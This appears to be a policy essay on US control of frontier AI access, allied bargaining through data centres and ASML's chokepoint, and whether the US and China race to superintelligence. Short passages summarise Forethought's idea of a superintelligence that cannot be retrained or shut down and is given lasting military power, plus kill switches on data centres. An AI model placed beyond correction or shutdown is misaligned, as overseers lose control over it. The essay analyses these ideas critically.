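Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, but Anthropic and the EU then argued for months about its type and scope, and the American order complicated the talks. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). By then the model was out of date, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving ENISA access. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a European plan for access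 to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had been among the first outside the United States to examine Mythos, but Anthropic did not give it version 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, published by ITPro, relays a Financial Times report that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Later that month, the White House asked that American officials review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants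 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding 5.1, and nobody has shown that the same preference explains it.

Some European companies had started looking for substitutes before June. Semafor reported in May that Mistral was in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos.

### Whether the order singled out allies

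Winter-Levy and his co-authors treat the episode as a reminder that much of the world depends on the whims of the US government for access to frontier AI. Leicht thinks allies overestimate their importance if they believe the order was about them. In his account, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He describes allies as "collateral damage" and says officials had not seriously considered the effects on them.

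Americans lost Fable too, which fits Leicht's account, but the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. If American laboratories learn to verify nationality, the next similar order could spare American customers, and much of the domestic pressure to lift it would disappear.

The restoration was also uneven, and nationality mattered in practice only for the restricted model, Mythos 5. Fable, the ordinary commercial model, came back for everyone on the same day. Mythos 5 went first to approved American organisations, and access for foreign institutions remained uncertain well after June.

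Leicht is probably right about the motive and Carnegie about the dependence, and the two don't conflict. Leicht's account may be more worrying for an ally. The Dutch government can negotiate with an administration that wants something from the Netherlands, but it has much less leverage if the administration didn't consider the Netherlands at all.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht prefers access deals to a joint laboratory, and allies could offer data centres as part of those deals. In a compute-for-access deal, a country offers an AI laboratory the land, permits and electricity to open a large data centre quickly. In return, the laboratory promises in writing that the country will have access parity, meaning its market gets the same models on the same terms as the American market. If Washington then considers cutting the country off, the laboratory has a reason to lobby against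 the restriction, because it would have to break its promise and might lose the data centre.

The country is mainly selling speed. Leicht says Anthropic pays $1.25bn a month to rent a computing cluster from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That $15bn a year suggests how much a laboratory will pay to avoid waiting for its own buildings. If a country can connect a large site to the grid a year or two sooner than Texas, it has something valuable to offer. It may not need a reputation for speed. Germany is normally slow to build, but it put up terminals for imported gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. A host should get the laboratory's promise in writing before construction starts, because its bargaining position weakens once the laboratory has the capacity it needs.

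The June loss of access exposed a gap in the usual definition of access parity. Parity guarantees only equal treatment, and for those 19 days everyone was treated equally because nobody had Fable. Anthropic could have signed parity agreements with every country in Europe without breaking any of them. A host that worries about losing service also needs a promise of continuity, such as a commitment to keep the previous model running.

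### The UAE, Norway and Britain

Three agreements from 2025 show what countries have obtained so far.

| Host | Announced | Planned size | What followed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1 gigawatt for OpenAI and its partners, on a campus planned for 5 gigawatts | In November Commerce approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42, the Emirati developer |
| Norway | July 2025 | 230 megawatts near Narvik, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as the first customer | In September Microsoft agreed to rent $6.2bn of capacity in Narvik over five years |
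| Britain | September 2025 | £31bn of promised American investment, plus up to 8,000 chips for OpenAI, possibly rising to 31,000 | In December Washington suspended work on the technology deal |

A gigawatt could run about 500,000 chips at Leicht's figure of just under 2 kilowatts per chip. That is five times the Norwegian plan and sixteen times the most that OpenAI envisaged for Britain. Losing the Emirati site would matter to an American laboratory, but it could replace 31,000 chips without much trouble. OpenAI's British project therefore gives the company little reason to fight Washington on Britain's behalf.

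The UAE has a different weakness, which is that the chips for its campus need export licences. The November approval covered only about 7% of the chips a gigawatt could power. The Commerce Department issues those licences and also wrote the June letter, so an administration annoyed with the UAE could cut off both chips and models through one department.

The Norwegian deal is between companies. Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, and Nscale, a British data-centre firm, are developing the site and can rent it to any paying customer, as their contract with Microsoft shows. Microsoft must pay them rent but has no particular obligation to the Norwegian state. If the government wanted a promise of access to models, it would have to make that a condition of the permits or the power supply.

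Britain did negotiate as a state, but it signed a non-binding memorandum, so Washington could delay the memorandum over unrelated complaints, including the one about food standards, without breaking any commitment.

The three hosting deals exchange sites and electricity for investment and computing capacity, which is useful, but none is known to include a promise of access parity. The June order made no exception for Emiratis, Norwegians or Britons. That is little evidence about whether hosting can work, because the order applied to Anthropic and the main partners in these deals were OpenAI and Microsoft. The GPT-5.6 preview is a slightly better test because OpenAI made that model. Only a small group received it, so ordinary customers in Abu Dhabi had to wait just like those in Ohio. No hosting agreement is known to have kept a model available after Washington wanted to restrict it.

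### Access to restricted cyber models

A parity clause that promises a country the same treatment as the American market wouldn't get it access to Mythos, because most American companies can't have the model either. The country's government would have to ask for parity between institutions, so that its cyber agency, for example, gets a new model on the same day as the American cyber agency.

The laboratory and Washington would then want to know how secure that agency is. One careless official or badly protected computer could give attackers a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software. An agreement would need common rules on who may use the model, on which machines, what the agency must log, and how quickly it must report the flaws it finds. Anthropic already requires every Glasswing partner to meet its security requirements, and it limits ENISA to defensive work. The UAE accepted similar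 terms for hardware in 2025, when it agreed to bring its national-security rules closer to America's so that chips would not leak to third countries. The EU's planned testing platform could serve the same purpose for models. If Washington accepted the platform once, each new release might not require months of argument.

Common standards could also make sudden shutdowns less likely. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. If governments had agreed on such a scale beforehand, Commerce would have had to explain why a low score justified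 a worldwide ban. Allies have good reason to ask to join the drafting, which so far involves mainly American companies.

But meeting the standards does not guarantee access. AISI had already tested earlier versions of Mythos, so Anthropic evidently trusted it with dangerous models, yet AISI still did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

### When Washington overrides the contract

A government can override any private contract in a crisis. Most commercial contracts excuse a supplier whose own government forbids delivery, so a customer in Norway would probably not be owed compensation. Hosting the servers in Norway wouldn't help much, because the laboratory can delete its weights remotely. Norway could cut the electricity in protest, but it would lose the income and still not have the model. Leicht accepts the main point, writing that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds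 this sort of administration."

Anthropic also may not always want to resist such orders. It called the June order a misunderstanding and fought to reverse it, but it believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. If the next jailbreak is as serious as Commerce thought this one was, Anthropic could side with the government instead of lobbying on a host country's behalf.

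But most decisions about access aren't made in a crisis. Companies routinely decide which countries get a new model first and which foreign agencies may test it. A written promise can bind the company in those cases, and Britain would have been in a stronger position over Mythos 5.1 with such a promise.

In an emergency, a contract is more likely to shorten a ban than to prevent it. Anthropic had a strong reason to get the June controls lifted quickly because, by its own count, it had withdrawn a product from hundreds of millions of people. If a future order affects only foreigners, the company will have less reason to act, because only its foreign revenue and any foreign data centres it relies on will be at stake. Hosting a data centre would give it more reason, probably modestly for a site the size of Norway's and perhaps considerably for one the size of the UAE's.

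A three-week ban is a nuisance for most users, though a bank under attack may not be able to wait. If a ban lasts years, a contract is of little use to anyone, and governments would need their own model or a way to penalize Washington for the ban, such as withholding parts of the chip supply chain.

A host would therefore do best to bargain for things a laboratory can still provide while obeying a US government order. The most useful is probably a guarantee that the previous model will keep running, with enough spare capacity for everyone who has to switch to it. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout June.

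## ASML and bargaining power from the chip supply chain

A country that faced a long American ban on AI models would need something to withhold in return. The usual example is ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on every leading AI chip. The Netherlands has controlled exports of those machines for years, but mostly in the way Washington asked.

### What ASML makes

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers. For each layer it coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film (photoresist), projects a pattern onto the film, develops it, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. ASML makes the machines that project the pattern, a step that engineers call lithography. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the formula that limits how fine the pattern can be:

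smallest feature = *k*₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and *k*₁ accounts for the rest of the process. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. Its standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33. If *k*₁ is 0.3 for both, the DUV machine can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure and the EUV machine about 12.

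Only ASML makes EUV machines. A fab can make finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei this way. But Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40% of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks SMIC can't shrink its chips any further with the tools it has. So fairly advanced chips are possible without EUV, but each working chip costs at least twice as much. SMIC also still depends on DUV machines, most of which ASML makes.

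### Chokepoints in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere

Chipmaking has several chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can block everyone else. In the table, the shares for Taiwan's TSMC and America's Nvidia come from *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) and are a few years old. The Japanese and Korean shares are rounded industry estimates for about 2025.

| Product or step | Main suppliers | Share of world market |
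|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Optics for ASML's machines | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) | 100% |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | about 90% |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | about 80% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | over 90% |
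| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia (United States) | 88% |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Korea's position is weaker than ASML's because an American company, Micron, makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies don't. Micron would still need years to build enough fabs to replace the Korean supply.

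### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. As Ereli summarises their argument, globalisation concentrated much of the world's exchange in a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it (which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

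ASML offers some knowledge of chip production capacity and some control over it. Its engineers service machines inside its customers' fabs, so the company has a good idea of how much each customer can produce. A government can keep a customer from expanding by refusing an export licence for ASML's machines.

But a state can use a hub only if it can give it orders, and more than one state can do that with ASML. Dutch law covers its headquarters and main factories, and American law covers its plants in Connecticut and San Diego, which make essential parts, including light sources. Germany could also stop production, because the German company Zeiss is the sole supplier of the lenses and mirrors. ASML tells its shareholders that if it lost Zeiss for long, it would effectively be unable to do business.

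### Who has decided where the machines go

In 2019 ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to China. The US government wanted to stop the sale but had no legal way to do it. American export law covers a foreign-made product if American parts make up a large enough share of its value, and this machine fell below the threshold. According to amuse, in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that favours leaving such decisions to President Trump, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

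Chinese fabs bought DUV machines instead. The Dutch government restricted the most advanced of these in 2023, and the United States went further by requiring its own licences for two older models. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained control over licensing those two models by bringing its rules into line with America's.

The latest dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. It would cover most of the remaining DUV machines. Allies would have 150 days in the Senate version, or 240 in the House version, to match American restrictions. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9bn of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The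 US is not the boss of Veldhoven", referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission joined the Dutch in opposing the bill.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The new draft would allow this with American permission, which is a small concession to the toolmakers but would also give Washington a say over the work of Dutch engineers on machines made in the Netherlands.

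So far, Washington has chosen the policy on China and the Dutch have issued or refused the licences. Dutch consent mattered in 2019, because the sale would have gone ahead if the Dutch had not agreed to block it, but they seem to have got very little in return. The MATCH Act would make their consent less valuable by giving Washington a way to act without it.

China is also putting pressure on ASML. In 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese rules by complying with American ones. ASML earned 29% of its revenue in China in 2025 and 19% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times for the latter figure.

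### A Dutch threat against the United States

If the US government barred Europeans from the best American models and showed no sign of relenting, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for new ASML machines bound for American fabs. It could also try to stop ASML from sending those fabs engineers, spare parts and software updates.

Refusing to supply new machines would have little effect at first, because the fabs would keep using the ones they have. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A new machine takes months to install and test, and a wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips, so growth in output would slow roughly a year after the refusal.

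American fabs also buy fairly few machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* says the United States accounted for 13% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 32% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in that quarter, none of which could go to China. If buyers outside China took them in proportion to their overall purchases, about three went to the United States. Most of Nvidia's best chips come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so an embargo on shipments to the United States would barely affect them. To have more effect, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan as well, which has done them no harm, or persuade it to join the embargo.

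Ending service would hurt more. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains that small errors accumulate when fabs expose a layer repeatedly, so machines need regular inspection and new parts to stay accurate. It is uncertain how soon output would fall without that work, though EUV machines might deteriorate faster than DUV machines because they are more complex. However, ASML has sites in twelve American states and a training centre in Phoenix, and the US government could press staff there to keep working until spare parts ran out. American output could fall noticeably within a year, but a fall within three months seems unlikely.

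Japan and South Korea could have a faster effect because they supply materials and parts that chipmakers use up. Japan's photoresist keeps for only months, so a fab can't store years of it, and every leading AI processor needs its own memory. If Korean companies stopped selling high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia's suppliers, shipments of finished AI processors could drop within a few months. None of these measures would switch off the chips already running in American data centres.

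The United States could retaliate by stopping shipments of light sources from San Diego. ASML could not finish new EUV machines without them, but TSMC would then get no new machines either, which would hurt Nvidia. Washington would probably prefer measures that do it less harm. It could restrict exports of AI chips to the Netherlands or put pressure on the American cloud companies that Dutch businesses rely on. It could also use tariffs and military support as leverage, which a country of 18 million people can't match.

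Suppose, for illustration, that the ban costs the Netherlands €10bn a year and the embargo needs 18 months to take effect. If Washington was going to lift the ban after a year anyway, the embargo would save nothing and invite retaliation. If the ban would otherwise last five years, a successful embargo would end it three and a half years early and save €35bn. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is €10.5bn, so carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if retaliation would cost less than that. The June ban on Claude Fable lasted 19 days, and no Dutch measure could have affected chip output in that time.

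A threat to withhold ASML's machines can work before anyone carries it out, since American chipmakers would start lobbying as soon as they believed it. They are more likely to believe it while machines are scarce. ASML expects demand to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030. If it withheld a machine from a fab in Arizona, it could sell that machine to a Korean fab at about the same price and lose little revenue. The Dutch government could also process licences for American customers slowly instead of imposing an embargo. That would be easy to reverse and harder for Washington to punish heavily.

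### Leicht's bottleneck strategy

Leicht recommends a broader version of this idea, which relies more on what an ally can add than on what it can withhold. He argues that as AI makes intelligence cheap, other constraints will limit what people can do with it, and that a middle power should specialise in easing one of them. It would then have an industry that profits from AI, and American companies and officials would have a reason to keep supplying it.

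Drug development shows how value moves to the steps that AI hasn't sped up. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two in the laboratory and eight in trials on patients. AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total to 8.2 years, and further laboratory improvements can save at most another 0.2 years. A country that can safely halve the length of trials saves four years. Leicht's own examples include making RNA vaccines, building robots, and collecting industrial data that AI developers can't get elsewhere. He thinks Germany and Japan are well placed in manufacturing, and Japan and South Korea in robotics.

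He also argues on military and economic grounds that if AI multiplies a country's existing industrial capacity, allies with factories are valuable even to the country with the best AI. As a rough illustration, China has about 30% of world manufacturing and the United States about 17%, so American AI would have to multiply output nearly 1.8 times as much as Chinese AI for the United States to match China. Japan, Germany and South Korea together add about 14 percentage points, which would close the gap without any advantage in AI.

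Leicht argues that governments should buy only enough computing power to run crucial models at home and put the rest of their effort into the chosen industry, borrowing if necessary. He wants them to negotiate early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. He thinks voters would accept this strategy more readily than a national AI laboratory, since it helps industries that already employ people and would still be useful if AI fell short of expectations. Chatham House similarly advises governments to concentrate on one or two niches, block foreign takeovers of key companies, and trade those companies' products for guaranteed long-term access.

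However, a bottleneck gives a country bargaining power only if few others can supply the same thing. Clinical trials may hold up every new drug, but dozens of countries have the hospitals and patients to run them. If Spain threatened to stop testing American drugs, the companies would move their trials to Poland. Spain could earn good money from faster trials, but it wouldn't gain any power over the US government. A German machine-tool maker with only one competitor, in Japan, would give Germany more power, provided the Japanese company didn't take over its orders.

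### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought, a British research organisation, is more worried that the United States will pull so far ahead that it no longer needs its allies' factories. For that case, it proposes that middle powers first keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI progress is fastest, then use it to make sure that American superintelligence refuses to help subjugate them.

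Middle powers first need access to the best models. Forethought suggests securing it by hosting data centres, using American AI so widely that companies would lose a lot by withdrawing it, and buying large stakes in the AI companies once they go public. Access alone might even be enough, because AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted suppliers to produce anything of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains could go to the owners of those other resources.

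Forethought also wants allies to have a credible alternative to depending on America, and sees China as the only one. Allies would back the United States against China as long as they got access, and would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China if they didn't. This is their strongest threat, but Washington has spent seven years preparing to block it. China also has less to offer in return while its companies publish their best models for free, since Europeans can use those without giving Beijing anything. A deal with China would become more attractive if its companies stopped publishing those models or if it had a real chance of overtaking America.

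A later measure would let allies destroy American data centres, for example through kill switches, if Washington broke its promises. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project. Without such a threat, the United States could honour a deal on chips until it had superintelligence and then ignore it. But Washington would have to give foreign governments the power to destroy its most valuable infrastructure, and using that power by mistake could start a war. Forethought thinks such a demand would become realistic only once governments understood what was at stake.

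In the second stage, allies would ask for a superintelligence that never attacks other countries or interferes with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. In Forethought's optimistic view, Americans would give up very little by agreeing, because they don't particularly want to conquer Britain or Japan, and they would gain allies with no reason to sabotage their data centres.

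Forethought also sets out a pessimistic view, which seems closer to the truth. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain the system, shut it down or build a stronger one without the restriction. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Other countries would also have trouble checking that the United States had done this. Inspectors could examine how developers trained the system, but they would also have to judge whether Americans with other AIs could ever overpower it. Forethought compares this judgment to predicting who would win a civil war.

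It therefore expects a gradual handover at best, and recommends that allies make smaller demands in the meantime. They could ask to see the rules that govern AI models inside the American government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These requests are reasonable even to someone who finds the rest of the plan far-fetched.

Forethought says that success at either stage would be enough, but the second stage depends on the strength that the first is supposed to preserve. If the first fails because the United States no longer needs its allies, the allies will have little left to bargain with. The second stage works as a backup only if allies win those commitments early, while the United States still needs their chips and support.

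### How long bottlenecks last, and who has them

Customers who fear being cut off look for substitutes, which weakens a chokepoint. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Lithography has changed more slowly. VietTimes puts China's own output of DUV machines at about five a year, while its fabs have imported 343 from ASML. A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines would give Americans the same incentive to find substitutes, and they would start with much better technology and friendlier suppliers. If the Netherlands carried out the threat once, it might well be useless the next time.

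Advanced AI could speed up the search by helping to design a new light source or a robot factory. Leicht replies that AI won't necessarily take away middle powers' niches, since countries gain by specialising even when one of them is better at everything, and the great powers will be busy with their race. This is a good argument that trade will continue but a weaker one for bargaining power, because the United States can profit from buying German machines and still manage without them if it has to. Even so, ASML will probably stay protected for some years, because suppliers need time to build and test precise parts, whatever a computer has designed.

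Most middle powers have no chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Chatham House admits that nobody knows which companies will hold a position like ASML's in the 2030s, so trying to create one is a long and expensive bet for a government. Some countries have more bargaining power than they realise. A reader of Forethought's plan pointed out that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still registered in Britain, which could take them over in an emergency. But after a takeover, the researchers might be gone and the computers might be in America.

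Portugal or Greece could still benefit from ASML if the EU treated a ban on any member as a ban on all. The Netherlands would then take most of the risk for countries that had contributed nothing, so those countries would have to share the cost. At the third-quarter rate, ASML sells American fabs about €4.4bn of equipment a year. Replacing that revenue would cost around 0.02% of the EU's GDP. Compensating the Dutch for American retaliation could cost far more, and the other members would have to promise the money before they knew how much was needed.

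## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

Forethought wrote its plan for a world in which the United States reaches superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. Many people in Washington think China is trying to get there first, and they call this the AI race. People also use the phrase for two other contests, one between companies for customers and one between governments for economic and military strength. All three could be happening at once, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

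### Three contests that share a name

The contest between companies is the easiest to see. American and Chinese developers compete for customers by cutting prices, bringing releases forward and advertising their benchmark scores.

A government competing for economic and military advantage wants its factories, exporters and armed forces to use AI well, and wants other countries to depend on its suppliers. This contest has no end point, and the country in second place can still benefit from it. Subsidies, military orders and export controls would be evidence of such a contest, and there are many of each. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described China's free open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. A congressional commission reported the same month that China's army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced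 chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

A race to superintelligence has a finish line because the racers believe that the first state to build it could dominate the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it assumes the winner can control what it has built. Proving that such a race is under way would require showing that leaders name AGI or superintelligence as a goal, move scarce chips from ordinary uses into one or two projects, keep the methods secret, and make large sacrifices to gain a few months.

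By that standard, China's free models are weak evidence against a race. A government that expected AI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let anyone download it, but a country that is behind gives away less by publishing its models.

### The American evidence

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, made the plainest call for a race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The recommendation shows what some influential Americans hoped for, but the commission can't commit the government to anything.

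Export controls are harder to interpret, because a government that only wanted to slow the Chinese army would also have restricted advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to these chips and to chipmaking equipment, partly because some officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain an irreversible lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, officials increasingly believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would stay on top. Officials' private remarks are better evidence of their motive. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China, and that each move aimed to keep China from getting there first.

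President Trump's administration talks about the race more loudly but seems to mean something different by it, a contest for customers and influence. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", but most of the plan is about getting American technology into as many countries as possible. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion that AGI is close "harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology instead of China's.

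The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Someone who wasn't racing might say this because they wanted to sell older chips, but someone who was racing and expected superintelligence by 2028 could also safely promise chips for 2029.

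### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks and governance of frontier AI, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not. In a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

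Amadori and colleagues quote him calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But he disputes the claim that Beijing is already trying to do this.

Part of his case concerns who gains from the claim, and the article in Transformer, by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that the company needed billions in public money because China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project." One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's submission on Trump's action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and used it to argue for measures ranging from faster construction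 of data centres to looser copyright rules.

These examples show that companies profit from talk of a race, but not that the talk is false, since companies can profit from true claims too. The article lists its publisher's main funder among the organisations that spread the idea in Washington, which goes against one of the publisher's own interests.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. In this scenario, American officials who believe China is racing restrict its access to chips to stop it catching up, and promise to dominate AI. Chinese officials had treated AI mainly as a way to raise growth, but some now decide that China needs superintelligence for its own safety, and the government starts a programme to build it. American intelligence agencies discover the programme, which makes the officials who first warned of a race appear to have been right.

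There is little direct evidence that this has started. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one conversation, but it is what one would expect to hear early in the process. Export controls give China more reason to race, but they also limit the chips it has to do so.

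### What China's leaders say they want

China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to a particular approach. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer adds that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end of a race.

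The Chinese government's actions are more informative than its publications, and it has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute. American companies have hundreds of thousands of chips in single data centres. To overtake them, a Chinese project would have to take chips from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, whose customers would notice the shortage. A large programme would therefore be harder to keep secret in China than in the United States, which has far more chips to spare.

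Spending also suggests that China isn't racing to superintelligence. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53bn in AI over three years, or about $18bn a year, while Microsoft spent about $80bn in 2025. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives both figures and argues that China is running several different races, to make models more efficient, get people to use them, and build AI into robots and factories. Kyle Chan, who wrote it, made the same case to a House committee in April 2026. But Chan attributes China's approach partly to constraints on its industry. That makes spending weaker evidence of China's aims, because a country that can't buy enough chips will concentrate on efficiency whether or not it wants superintelligence.

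Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have expressed similar ambitions. Several prominent Chinese scientists think true AGI will need a body to learn by acting in the physical world. One of them, Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. If he is right, a national AGI effort might look like robotics research, and American observers who track only data centres could easily miss it.

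There is fairly good evidence that Chinese policy aims mainly at wide adoption of AI, but much weaker evidence about what Xi Jinping would do if he came to believe superintelligence was close and China could build it. American policy is more mixed. Fear of losing the race to AGI shaped the Biden administration's controls, while Trump's officials disagree about how soon AGI will come. The people most clearly racing to superintelligence work for American companies.

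### Calls to slow down, and the pauses

In 2026 some of those people asked for the race to slow. Staff at AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the second half of the year over safety concerns.

This evidence is mainly about competition between companies. A company that believed a few weeks could decide the race would be very reluctant to pause, so the pauses suggest that neither company thought the race was that close to its end. They may also have felt safe pausing because their closest competitors had problems too. Both companies paused voluntarily, so the pauses are not evidence of whether the US government would hold back.

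Amodei had earlier called for tighter chip controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. The two positions fit together if a large lead gives the leader time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in 2024, when he said the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. (Whether leaders do in practice spend their lead on safety is a separate dispute.)

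Trump refused to slow down. In September he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to. He has also said that he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. These statements are good evidence of a contest for national power but poor evidence that he is aiming at superintelligence, because he uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

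### The talks between Washington and Beijing

That habit has made the diplomacy confusing. On 25 September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The next day, China's State Council described the same agreement but used "AI" in both places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue's name therefore doesn't show that either government is pursuing superintelligence or trying to prevent it.

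Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said the two countries would keep competing.

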